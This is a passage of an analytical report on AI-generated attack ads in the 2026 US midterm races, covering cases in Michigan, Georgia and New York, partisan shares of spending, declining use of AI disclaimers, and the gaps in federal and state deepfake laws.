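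The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting and records about him and about "individuals associated with or supportive of his campaign". The group thus conceded that some of the material came from other people, and the ad gives viewers no way to tell which.

Republicans had a genuine recording to use. Fox News' *Michigan senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed takes heat for Khamenei comments* reports that in leaked audio, El-Sayed said he didn't want to comment on the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, because people in Dearborn were sad about it. Voters could reasonably have held that against him. But declining to comment on an enemy's death is very different from "Death to America", and an ad that played the audio would have let voters hear the difference.

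The ad's AI disclaimer was much better than the faint one on the NRSC's Talarico video, because it appeared in writing and was also read aloud. But its wording, "created in whole or in part" with AI, didn't specify which part. Nobody would mistake the board game for real footage, but attack ads often use real family photos, so viewers who heard the disclaimer might still have assumed that it referred only to the game.

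It isn't clear what the ad cost or where it ran, though AdImpact had a copy in its catalogue. A federal filing lists $92,187.50 in spending against El-Sayed, but that money may have paid for something else. If it did pay for this ad, the purchase was small compared with the $49.56 million that sponsors spent on the Michigan Senate race in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. On average, they spent $92,187.50 in less than 40 minutes. The ad still got national coverage from CNN and Axios. There is no published count of how many people saw it, so the share who saw it through the news can't be calculated.

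Solender quotes no reply from El-Sayed, who had responded to an earlier fake. Kevin Kijewski, a Republican candidate for state attorney general, had posted AI-generated footage of El-Sayed setting a chair on fire. El-Sayed said the man in the video was not him, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *US senate candidate El-Sayed touches on AI deepfake spreading online*. That denial was enough to answer a single invented act, but a denial of the board game would also have had to address Piker.

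The ad was also part of a wider campaign that stressed El-Sayed's background. NOTUS's *Republicans Are Running Ads Attacking ‘Abdulrahman Mohamed El-Sayed’* describes conventional ads that used his full name, and a speech in which Trump over-enunciated it and called him "a man of hate". The ad made the same appeal visually, by showing women in niqabs. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had backed El-Sayed in the primary, said the name-calling was ugly and predicted it wouldn't work. El-Sayed won the seat, and by November 9 Crozier (2026) was calling him senator-elect in *'Habibi PAC' treasurer led other PACs accused of misleading voters*.

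### Georgia: a Senate portrait that talks

A prominent deepfake appeared in Georgia's Senate race almost a year before the vote. On November 10, 2025, Representative Mike Collins, one of three Republicans competing to face Senator Jon Ossoff, released a video in which Ossoff seems to say, "I just voted to keep the government shut down."

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) explains that Collins's campaign made the ad from Ossoff's official Senate portrait. The campaign animated the portrait and added a synthetic voice reading a script it had written, so the ad was partly edited and partly generated. The suit and the Senate pin on the lapel came from the real photograph, which helped the ad look official, but the movement and sound were fake.

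Ossoff had voted against ending the shutdown, but he never said the rest of the script, in which he admits that he has "only seen a farm on Instagram" and asks "who cares?" about people who receive food aid. The NRSC could defend its Schumer video by pointing to a real quotation, but Collins made up a confession for his opponent, as Brian Shortsleeve later did for Maura Healey in Massachusetts.

The video fooled at least one viewer, although its lines are so exaggerated that many would have suspected a joke. Patricia Murphy, the newspaper's columnist, learned of it from a friend who called her, amazed that Ossoff would say such things. Such direct evidence is rare for any of these ads. Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told WSB-TV that "some people are going to believe what they see".

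The video had a small AI disclaimer. To see it on a phone, viewers had to open the video full screen and then tap again to clear a caption that covered it. Anyone who watched the video while scrolling through X would have missed the disclaimer.

Georgia's Democratic Party accused Collins of trying to deceive voters. Collins's campaign said it would be "at the forefront" of tactics that got past "lopsided legacy media coverage". Two Republican state representatives who had led an effort to criminalise deceptive campaign deepfakes had endorsed Collins. The campaign of Derek Dooley, another Republican in the primary, mocked Collins for "shooting himself in the foot", according to an Atlanta Journal-Constitution report that the Democratic Party of Georgia republished.

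Ossoff pledged not to use deepfakes, as the newspaper reported in *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). The pledge didn't stop his campaign from misleading people in other ways. In June 2026, Ossoff ran an ad saying that Collins had admitted Trump was in the Epstein files, the records of the investigations into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False because the ad left out critical facts, as Brasch explains in *Did Mike Collins ‘admit’ that Trump was in the Epstein files?*

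Later in 2026, the Senate Leadership Fund ran a series of AI-generated ads that showed Ossoff having beauty treatments. They mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup and said he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record". According to Solender, the ads had no AI disclaimer, and Georgia law didn't require one.

These scenes are easier to believe than the farm on Instagram because they are less outrageous. Anyone who often appears on television has probably sat in a makeup chair, possibly with a camera present. A viewer who had heard about the spending might well have thought the footage was real, especially since there was no disclaimer. The claim about spending is easier to check than the footage, because federal campaigns have to report what they spend.

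In a C-SPAN interview, Ossoff called the ads a "slippery slope toward the destruction of truth in political debate" and said the one in question "should come down immediately". He also called on Collins to condemn it and said Collins had used deepfakes to lie to voters, according to a transcript from the video archive Grabien. Collins had used deepfakes before, but the Senate Leadership Fund made the new ads.

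The best-documented case in Georgia's race for governor was a digital ad made in November 2025 by Keep Georgia Strong, a super PAC backing Attorney General Chris Carr. In it, two AI-generated sports podcasters, "JT" Todd and Jeff Walker, banter about the candidates. The ad had no disclaimer. Someone familiar with it told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that AI characters were no different from actors reading the same lines.

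That comparison fits most of the script, since actors have long played ordinary citizens in ads. But podcasters have audiences and reputations, so viewers might mistake a clip of two of them discussing a race for independent commentary.

### New York: a walk in the park with Mamdani

Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, used AI repeatedly against the Democratic incumbent, Kathy Hochul. In one 43-second video, Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, introduce themselves while walking through a sunny park. A voiceover calls Hochul "the political delusion pill", as Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. Hochul also reminds Mamdani, "don't say affordable".

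*More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that Hochul never said that and that the walk never took place. The sponsor's name stays on the screen in small type throughout, but the ad never mentions AI. Goldin writes that it looks at first like a typical campaign ad. A viewer could briefly think that Hochul and Mamdani had made it.

The pharmaceutical joke then marks it as a parody, at least for people who keep watching with the sound on.

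New York law required a notice on such media but exempted satire and parody. Blakeman seemed to rely on the exemption, saying, "People find it humorous. They like satire", according to 404 Media. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August about his use of AI in ads.

Another Blakeman ad discloses its use of AI with on-screen text that reads, "We asked AI what a truthful Kathy Hochul ad would look like." The ad then depicts Hochul attending an upscale dinner and standing outside a police precinct while a man offers her crack. The text works as a disclaimer, but it also suggests that the depiction is impartial because it came from AI. The output of a chatbot or video generator is not special evidence of what a truthful Hochul would say, and Blakeman's campaign decided what to ask for and which results to broadcast.

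A third ad uses a fictional character instead of a real person's likeness. The Tooth Fairy can't find enough cash for the children and complains that she "just can't afford to be the Tooth Fairy in Kathy Hochul's New York". A campaign could have filmed the same scene with an actor in costume. Many other ads make the same complaint about the cost of living, and the scene is obviously fictional.

Super PACs allied with Blakeman also ran AI-generated ads against Hochul. Solender found that the sponsors disclosed their use of AI more clearly in some ads than in others.

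### North Carolina: misleading without AI

In North Carolina's Senate race, a super PAC supporting Republican Michael Whatley ran an ad about a woman who was murdered in 2025. In the ad, her father speaks against Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate. The ad implies that the man accused of the murder was among the prisoners released during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Cooper was governor. Fact-checkers found that he was not among them and that Cooper had nothing to do with his release.

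The deception didn't depend on AI. The father's grief was real, but the ad falsely connected two events. A coder looking for distorted hands or a synthetic voice would have found nothing wrong, yet the ad blamed Cooper in part for a killing, a far more serious charge than any in the salon ads against Ossoff.

Cooper's campaign also used real material, including a television ad that quoted Whatley on affordability. The quotations were accurate but somewhat old, and some had been truer or easier to defend when Whatley said them. The Obama clip in Michigan had the same problem, which a date on the screen would have largely solved.

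It is unclear whether any sponsor in the race used AI to alter footage of Cooper or Whatley.

### What viewers could check, and whether corrections reached them

| Ad | What was real | What the sponsor added | AI disclaimer | Correction or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed's board game and family photo | Campaign events with Piker | Both scenes and the cards | Written and spoken | DW checked the 9/11 claim when Rogers made it |
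| Collins's Ossoff video | The vote and the portrait | Movement, voice and script | Small, hidden on phones | Newspaper column, party statement |
| Ossoff's beauty treatments | Reported spending on hair and makeup | The treatments | None | Ossoff on C-SPAN |
| Pro-Carr podcast | The race the hosts discuss | The two hosts | None | Newspaper report |
| Hochul and Mamdani in the park | Their identities and offices | The walk and the conversation | None | Complaint and press coverage |
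| "Truthful" Hochul ad | Her identity and office | The dinner and the precinct scene | Text saying "We asked AI" | Press coverage |
| Murder ad against Cooper | The father's testimonial | A false connection, without AI | Not applicable | Fact-check |

None of the AI ads in the table is a clear case of quietly changing a few words in a genuine recording. Collins's video comes closest, but everything Ossoff says in it is new. Small edits may have been rare because campaigns that wanted attention had little use for changes nobody would notice. Reporters and the Wesleyan coders are also more likely to miss such edits than any other kind, so the lack of them among the best-known cases is weak evidence that campaigns didn't make them.

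Viewers could check the facts behind an ad more easily than its pictures. Ossoff's vote was on the public record, and El-Sayed's events with Piker and Ossoff's spending on makeup had been in the news. But someone who confirmed that Ossoff had voted against reopening the government might have been more inclined to believe the line about farms later in the fake speech.

Conversely, a candidate can condemn the fake without addressing the factual charge. In Pennsylvania, Republican Stacy Garrity ran an ad in which an AI-generated Governor Josh Shapiro says he fast-tracked data centers after receiving $5 million in political contributions. The fake Shapiro also says that AI made the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers". Shapiro's spokesperson called it "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit", a response that did not address the contributions.

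In Kentucky's 6th district, the Democrat Zach Dembo responded that he had expected opponents to lie about his record but "did not expect them to lie about my appearance". Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic House candidate in Wisconsin, sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over a series of online AI ads, according to Walker. Such a letter might get an ad taken down, but people who saw the ad may never hear about the letter.

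No one has published figures on how many viewers of these ads also saw a correction, and the ads and corrections often appeared in different places. Collins posted his video on X, while Murphy corrected it in a newspaper column. The Senate Leadership Fund could keep paying to show its ads to Georgians, but a C-SPAN interview reaches mainly people who follow politics closely. Press coverage could also spread a fake to people who had never seen it, a dilemma Egan and Stein described in Texas.

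A disclaimer inside the ad avoids this problem because it reaches everyone who watches that version of the ad to the end. Front Line Action's spoken notice therefore reached its viewers better than any later fact-check could, although it didn't identify which scenes were fake. Murphy's friend got a correction to the Ossoff video only after phoning a journalist to ask about it.

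## Why most of the ads came from Republicans

Republicans sponsored most of the deepfakes in the Texas, Michigan, Georgia and New York races and most of the ads on the national list. In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project attributed 70 percent of the AI-generated ads it had found to Republican or conservative sponsors. By October 11, their share was 81 percent and the Democrats' was 12 percent, according to Greenwood. Rogelberg puts the Republican share of the spending at 88 percent.

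| Count | Republican ads | Democratic ads | Other ads | Republican spending | Democratic spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 70% | 18% | 12% | not given | not given |
| September 4 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 83% | 14% |
| October 11 | 81% | 12% | 7% | 88% | not given |
| Published November 12 | 90% reported, but probably a share of spending | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The "other" ads came from independent candidates and groups campaigning on issues that don't clearly belong to either party. The May shares are rough because the list then had only 33 ads, so each ad made up three percentage points. The 90 percent in the last row is Deck's figure.

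### Republicans' larger budgets

Republican spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $66.4 million in early September to $120.6 million on October 11. Spending by all sponsors rose by about $57 million over the same period, so Republicans accounted for roughly 95 percent of the increase and everyone else for about $3 million. Rounding in the published percentages could move the 95 percent figure by about two points either way.

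Democrats were still making the ads. Their share of the list implies about 18 ads in September and 26 in October, but they can't have spent much on the new ones.

Republicans' larger ad budgets explain only a small part of the gap. In Senate races from September 28 to October 11, Republicans accounted for 58 percent of the two parties' ad spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. If both parties had spent the same fraction of their budgets on AI-generated ads, Republicans would have paid for about 58 percent of those ads, not 88 or 95 percent. Their share of spending was smaller over the whole cycle, when the Republican side's $5.51 billion was less than half of all political ad spending.

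### Does the count exaggerate the gap?

The Wesleyan coders are more likely to notice a fake senator in a beauty salon than a few AI-generated faces in a crowd. If Democrats mostly used AI for crowds and backgrounds, the list would understate their share of AI-generated ads.

This doesn't seem to be the main explanation. If it were, the team's wider search after May should have found more of the quiet uses and raised the Democratic share, but that share fell from 18 to 11 percent. The May list was short, though, and the general election campaign had begun since then, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

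A survey of campaign professionals about their use of AI provides better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what coders can see. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 61 percent of the Republicans and 25 percent of the Democrats used AI to generate images, video or audio. For ad creative, the shares were 68 and 39 percent. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that only 68 people took the survey, with roughly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats. The percentages fit a sample of 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, which would make the 61 and 25 percent 19 and seven people. Even so, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

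The survey supports a real and large gap between the parties. If the parties had equal numbers of professionals, and everyone who generated material with AI made the same number of ads, Republicans would have made about 71 percent of the two parties' AI-generated ads. Their share on the October list was higher, at 87 percent, perhaps partly because the coders missed some Democratic ads and partly because Republicans who used AI made more ads each.

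### Republican reliance on outside groups

Republicans' share of spending rose by five points between September and October, while their share of the ads rose by only one point. Their greater reliance on outside groups, which pay more for airtime, probably helps to explain the difference. But higher rates can't explain why Republicans had 81 percent of the ads, since each ad counts once regardless of what its airtime costs.

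Groups might also have been more willing to take risks than candidates, who must approve their own television ads. The published counts don't separate group ads from candidate ads, but Ken Paxton, Mike Collins and Bruce Blakeman all used deepfakes under their own names. Democratic groups also had plenty of money. Pro-Democratic advertisers spent about $24 million on the Michigan Senate race in the two weeks to October 11, and only $6 million of that came from Abdul El-Sayed's campaign. Yet the AI-generated ads that drew national attention there attacked El-Sayed. Reliance on groups raised the dollar total, but it doesn't explain why Republican groups chose AI and Democratic groups mostly didn't.

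### Consultants' habits

In AAPC's March 2026 survey, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily for work, up from 44 and 28 percent a year earlier.

The difference in AI use between the parties' consultants is too small to account for nearly seven Republican ads for every Democratic one. By March, Democratic consultants were also using AI more than Republican consultants had in spring 2025. If daily use led naturally to AI-generated ads, Democrats should have been making many by the autumn.

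*The Politics of AI* found that among American workers, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for education. Among people who work in politics, Republicans use AI more. In a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 69 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats used it daily, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

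The consultants disagreed much more about whether AI was good for politics. In the AAPC survey, 56 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats called its role in campaigns over the past year mostly positive. This difference in opinion may matter more than daily use, because a consultant who drafts memos with a chatbot may still not want to air an AI-generated video of an opponent on television.

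Most Democratic consultants did not reject AI ads on principle, however. According to FiftyPlusOne, 56 percent of them said an ad made entirely with AI was ethical if the campaign disclosed the AI, compared with 68 percent of Republicans. Without disclosure, the figures were 11 and 20 percent. In the Anchor Change survey, 86 percent of Democrats said AI would be essential for staying competitive within one or two election cycles, compared with 65 percent of Republicans.

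### Did Republican voters welcome the ads?

Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project thinks the difference comes from how each party's voters react to AI. Campaigns are slow to adopt new technology, he told Rogelberg, partly because they worry about how their own supporters will respond. Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to AI-generated ads because Donald Trump and other Republican leaders had publicly supported the AI industry's building boom.

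Polls support part of this explanation. The closest comparison, Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), found that 59 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans viewed businesses' use of AI in ads negatively. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

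Republican voters were less hostile to AI in ads than Democrats, but they were not enthusiastic. Fewer than three in ten Republicans viewed AI in business ads positively, and majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents disapproved of using it to create people or voices. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts and found that large majorities in both parties favored barring campaigns from using deepfakes. Given these polls, a Republican sponsor could reasonably expect its voters to tolerate an AI-generated factory, but had much less reason to think they would like a deepfake of Talarico.

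Ridout's explanation also fits poorly with the timing. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats by about 15 points, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). When the NRSC released its Schumer deepfake in October 2025, the latest Pew figures showed no partisan gap in concern about AI for Republicans to exploit.

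The parties' views of AI companies were also roughly the same in 2024, and The Washington Times (2026) links their later divergence to the policies of Trump's new administration. Republican voters may have warmed to AI because their leaders did. In that case, Republicans started making the ads by following someone else's example, and the voters' attitudes then made it safer to continue.

### The White House's example

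Republicans were probably following Trump's example. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that Republicans would exploit AI in the midterms and pointed to the White House's AI-generated memes. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported the following April that the White House's digital team "sets the tone" for the party.

Collins said much the same after criticism of the Ossoff deepfake: "Our team is doing it just like the White House." This is unusually direct evidence because the ad's sponsor named the White House as its model. But it comes from only one campaign, and Collins had an obvious reason to invoke Trump in a Republican primary.

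Republicans then learned that the ads did them little political harm. David Weigel of Semafor described the backlash against the Schumer video as "brief and minor". By April 2026, the NRSC had made more than half a dozen AI-generated spots about Democrats. One showed Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, posing outside a women's bathroom with a purple-haired, bearded man. Weigel wrote that Democrats eventually stopped complaining about such videos.

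Trump's example also affected California governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat. Newsom's social media accounts used more AI imagery than those of any other Democratic campaign, mostly to parody Trump.

AI also suited the Republicans' message. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), noted that AI let them show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The technique suited Democrats just as well, since they could have shown every Republican candidate beside Trump, but most of them didn't use it.

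### Why Democrats held back

Democratic strategists gave several reasons in 2026 why most of the ads came from Republicans. Kelly Dietrich, founder of the National Democratic Training Committee, said Democrats were focusing on affordability and wanted to deliver their message honestly (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Valentina Perez of the Democratic ad firm GMMB said the firm asks clients whether obvious AI would undercut an ad's message. Karthik Ganapathy, co-founder of a Democratic political committee that wants guardrails on AI, said many Americans feel they are losing out from the technology and want someone to stand up to the big tech companies.

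Dietrich's explanation is flattering to Democrats, but they also ran misleading ads without AI, such as Ossoff's about Collins and the Epstein files. Perez and Ganapathy describe a more practical problem, that a candidate who attacks data centers or warns about lost jobs looks hypocritical in an ad with AI-generated actors. Weigel made a similar point and added that progressives punish campaigns for using "slop", while conservatives don't. Many Democrats also worried about artists and camera crews losing work.

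The Gallup figures support the idea that Democratic sponsors faced more irritation from their own side. Political professionals in the two parties differed less in their stated fears. In the Anchor Change survey, 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about a voter backlash. That gap of nine points compares with 36 points for generating images, video or audio. Many Republicans shared the worry and made the ads anyway. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who worked on the survey, told Semafor that there was "no prize for running an artisanal campaign" and that his side had an advantage because it was willing to take risks.

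It is unclear whether Democrats would have faced the backlash they feared. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). But people asked about AI on its own may give it far more weight than they would when choosing between two candidates they already have opinions about.

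Some Democrats thought their party was being too cautious about AI. Julian Mulvey, whose firm makes content for Zohran Mamdani, told Semafor that "Democrats should be using AI in ad-making". He approved of California's restrictions on putting words in opponents' mouths, but thought AI offered so many ways to tell a story visually that the party shouldn't ignore it.

Some political operatives doubted the Republican approach. They warned Axios that most voters could now recognise fakes, and that deepfakes might annoy people or make the sponsor look dishonest.

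### Rules, pledges and Democratic uses of AI

The Democratic National Committee's AI policy covered the software its staff could use. It did not ban AI-generated ads or apply to Democratic candidates. The policy barred staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. An official told Axios that Gemini worked well with the committee's existing tools and that staff were using AI more under the policy.

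Ossoff's promise not to use deepfakes was a firmer commitment, but it bound only his campaign. Dietrich's organisation recommends against making fake videos of opponents in its course on AI for progressive campaigns, which more than 1,000 people had taken by October. Individual Democratic campaigns and firms were also more likely than Republican ones to have written rules on AI. In the Anchor Change survey, 32 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans had a formal AI policy, and 52 percent of Republicans had no policy.

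Democrats in Congress also wanted legal limits. Representative Julie Johnson of Texas proposed letting candidates sue over "materially deceptive" AI ads. The New Leadership PAC, which supported her rival Colin Allred, had used such images against her in the Democratic primary. Johnson told Semafor that she didn't much mind AI-generated ads that used her face, but objected to a picture of her with Trump and Kristi Noem because the meeting had never happened. At least one Democratic group was therefore willing to use the guilt-by-association technique against another Democrat.

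Democratic sponsors had spent about $11 million on AI-generated ads by early September. They spent an average of roughly $620,000 per ad, more than the Republicans' $507,000. So a few Democratic sponsors were spending heavily on AI-generated ads, even though most avoided the technology.

Much Democratic use of AI was invisible to voters. About 200 campaigns used CampSight, a tool that tracks what chatbots tell people about candidates and suggests how to improve the answers. It comes from the advocacy arm of the progressive group Run for Something. The fundraising firm Authentic used AI to draft emails as soon as news broke. It also tested its appeals on AI-generated donors, but stopped when the donors began repeating stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color".

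### Republican voters' doubts about AI

Republican sponsors could not count on their voters staying relaxed about AI. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said in late September that AI was developing too quickly. A Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites found that 63 percent of Republicans opposed building data centers in their area. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more worried about AI's environmental effects over the previous year.

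These polls show a good deal of Republican unease, but it is less clear that the unease was growing. In the poll The Washington Times reported in May, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Opposition to a nearby data center may also have more to do with land and electricity bills than with campaign videos.

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In April, 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. Labow's poll later that month offered "neither" as an answer, and 39 percent chose it, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more.

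## Why most of the ads carried no AI disclaimer

Most sponsors of AI-generated ads didn't tell viewers about the AI, and in many cases no law clearly required them to. In May 2026, 48 percent of the ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list had an AI disclaimer. The share fell to 31 percent in early September and 27 percent on October 11.

| Count | Ads on the list | With an AI disclaimer | Without one | Share with one |
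|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | 16 | 17 | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | about 51 | about 113 | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | about 59 | about 161 | 27% |

Disclaimers were less common among the ads the team added each time than the totals suggest. About 35 of the 131 ads added between May and September had one (27 percent), as did eight or nine of the 56 added by October 11 (about 15 percent).

Part of this drop comes from how the team searched. When it published its first count in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), it was still finding ads mainly through disclaimers and news reports. Searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads quickly, while coders who watch for AI visuals add mostly unlabelled ones, so the 48 percent was probably too high. The drop after September is harder to explain this way because the coders were established by then. Sponsors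 may also have become less willing to label their ads.

The true share of ads with a disclaimer is almost certainly below 27 percent, because nearly all the ads the team missed had none. If the team missed as many ads as it found, and none of the missed ads had a disclaimer, the share would be about 13 percent.

Ads with more money behind them were less likely to have a disclaimer. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. That is an average of about $550,000 for each unlabelled ad and $345,000 for each labelled one.

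These rates don't measure how many ads broke the law. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver, points out in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) that the list includes many uses of AI other than deceptive impersonation. Most state laws don't apply to AI-generated imagery of a factory or sunset.

### No federal labelling rule

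Federal law requires sponsors to say who paid for an ad, but not whether they used AI. Two agencies considered changing this in 2024.

The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to write a rule applying its ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to deepfakes. The FEC declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban applies whatever technology a candidate uses.

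That ban only forbids federal candidates and their staff or agents from fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent or another party on a matter that damages that opponent or party. It doesn't require a label, and this part of the law doesn't cover independent super PACs. Even Mike Collins's fake Jon Ossoff speech would be a difficult case. Collins was a federal candidate and the words were damaging, but he posted the video on his own account with a small disclaimer, so he could deny that he was posing as Ossoff's campaign. At the start of May 2025, the FEC also lost the quorum it needs to adopt rules.

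In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a broader disclosure requirement. Broadcasters and cable and satellite companies would have had to ask sponsors whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, say so on air and in their public files. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had opposed the proposal, became the agency's chair in January 2025, and the proposal had not become a rule by the 2026 campaign. It would not have covered ads on streaming services or social media, so it would have missed much connected TV advertising.

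Congress passed no law requiring AI disclaimers on political ads. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in 2023, would have required them. Neither chamber voted on it, according to Political Bytes' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns* (2026). A Senate committee approved two related bills in May 2024, one on deceptive fakes of federal candidates and one on disclaimers, but the full Senate never voted on them. In *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (June 2026), the law firm Wiley was still advising clients that federal law did not regulate these ads.

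### Why stations couldn't act as a check

Television stations cannot insist on a disclaimer when the sponsor is a candidate, because Section 315 of the federal Communications Act bars broadcasters from censoring candidates' ads. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that stations were therefore immune from defamation suits over what candidates say in those ads.

The protection applies to ads that include the candidate's own voice or picture. Ken Paxton approved the "King James" ad on screen, so a Texas station that sold him time could not have rejected it for showing a fake James Talarico. The station could have rejected the song parody from Citizens for Sanity, because the group is not a candidate. Stations can also be sued for airing a group's defamatory ad, which gives them a reason to ask groups for evidence.

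Outside groups bought much of the airtime in the biggest Senate races, so stations could have refused a large share of the AI-generated ads. But a station that refuses an ad loses the sale, and outside groups pay the highest rates. Without a rule that bound every station, a sponsor could also have taken a rejected ad to a competing station.

### What state laws cover

The three co-directors of the Wesleyan count blame the lack of disclaimers on a "patchwork of state legislation" in the subtitle of *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026). The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026. Langehennig reports that 28 of them required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. Greenwood's October figure of 30 states with disclaimer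 laws may include some of the bans.

The laws differ in nearly every important detail. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the Minnesota law at length, and a court ruling discussed below sets out Hawaii's.

| State | What the law restricts | When it applies | Intent or knowledge | Penalties | Status by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
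| Texas | Deepfake videos, even with a label | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | In force |
| Minnesota | Realistic deepfakes made without the person's consent | 90 days before an election or nominating convention, and after absentee voting starts | Knew or should have known it was fake, and meant to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Criminal penalties; state and local candidates also lose their nomination or office | In force, but under challenge |
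| Montana | AI content meant to deceive voters, unless labelled | 60 days before an election | Intent to deceive | Civil penalties, or up to two years in prison | A judge blocked enforcement in September |
| Hawaii | Believable fakes in election messages, unless labelled | February to November of election years | Recklessness about the risk of harm | Fines, lawsuits and criminal charges | A judge struck it down in January |

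Time windows leave out a lot of advertising. If the later $187 million total runs to election day, sponsors had spent roughly $125 million of it by October 4, when the Texas window opened. A national 30-day window would have covered only about a third of the money, and a 90-day window about two thirds.

Intent requirements make a case harder to prove. Maryland's ban, which took effect on June 1, 2026, applies only if someone knowingly or recklessly uses a deepfake to produce materially false information, for a purpose such as influencing votes. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but it doesn't define harm. Langehennig notes that misleading voters about a candidate is not automatically a violation. A conviction can bring five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

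Most states also exempt satire and parody. The exemption protects jokes that nobody would believe, but it gives almost any sponsor of an attack ad an argument for leaving out the label, as Bruce Blakeman did in New York. In most states the person in the deepfake can sue, but Maryland leaves enforcement to the state. Colorado and Washington require labels in a file's metadata as well as on the screen, according to Wiley.

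### Paxton's "King James" ad under two state laws

Paxton released the ad in early September, before the period covered by Texas's deepfake law began, so the release itself was legal under that law. The law also covers later distribution, so if the campaign was still running the ad after October 4, a prosecutor could have considered whether it met the other parts of the offence.

Some of those parts are easy to establish. The video shows a real person, Talarico, doing something that never happened, and a campaign ad is meant to influence an election. Intent to deceive is harder to prove. Paxton could point to the crayon, the AI disclaimer and the real quotations behind parts of the monologue. A prosecutor could reply that the disclaimer appears only after 20 seconds and that the campaign mixed invented words with the real ones. These facts probably wouldn't prove intent beyond a reasonable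 doubt, as a criminal conviction requires.

Minnesota's law would have covered the ad from the day of its release, because the law's 90-day window opened on August 5. Talarico had not consented, and Paxton's campaign knew the footage was fake. Prosecutors would have to show that the video was "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it showed something Talarico really did, but they would not need to prove an intent to deceive.

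A reasonable person might doubt that a Senate candidate would rewrite Genesis in crayon, but could still believe that Talarico had spoken the lines. The disclaimer might help Paxton even though Minnesota's law makes no exception for labelled videos. In February 2026, a federal appeals court held that videos labelled as parody are not deepfakes under the law, because the label makes clear that they should not be taken as fact. A plain AI disclaimer may not have the same effect, because it only describes how the pictures were made, and a campaign can use AI to re-enact a real event.

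### Do state laws reach federal races?

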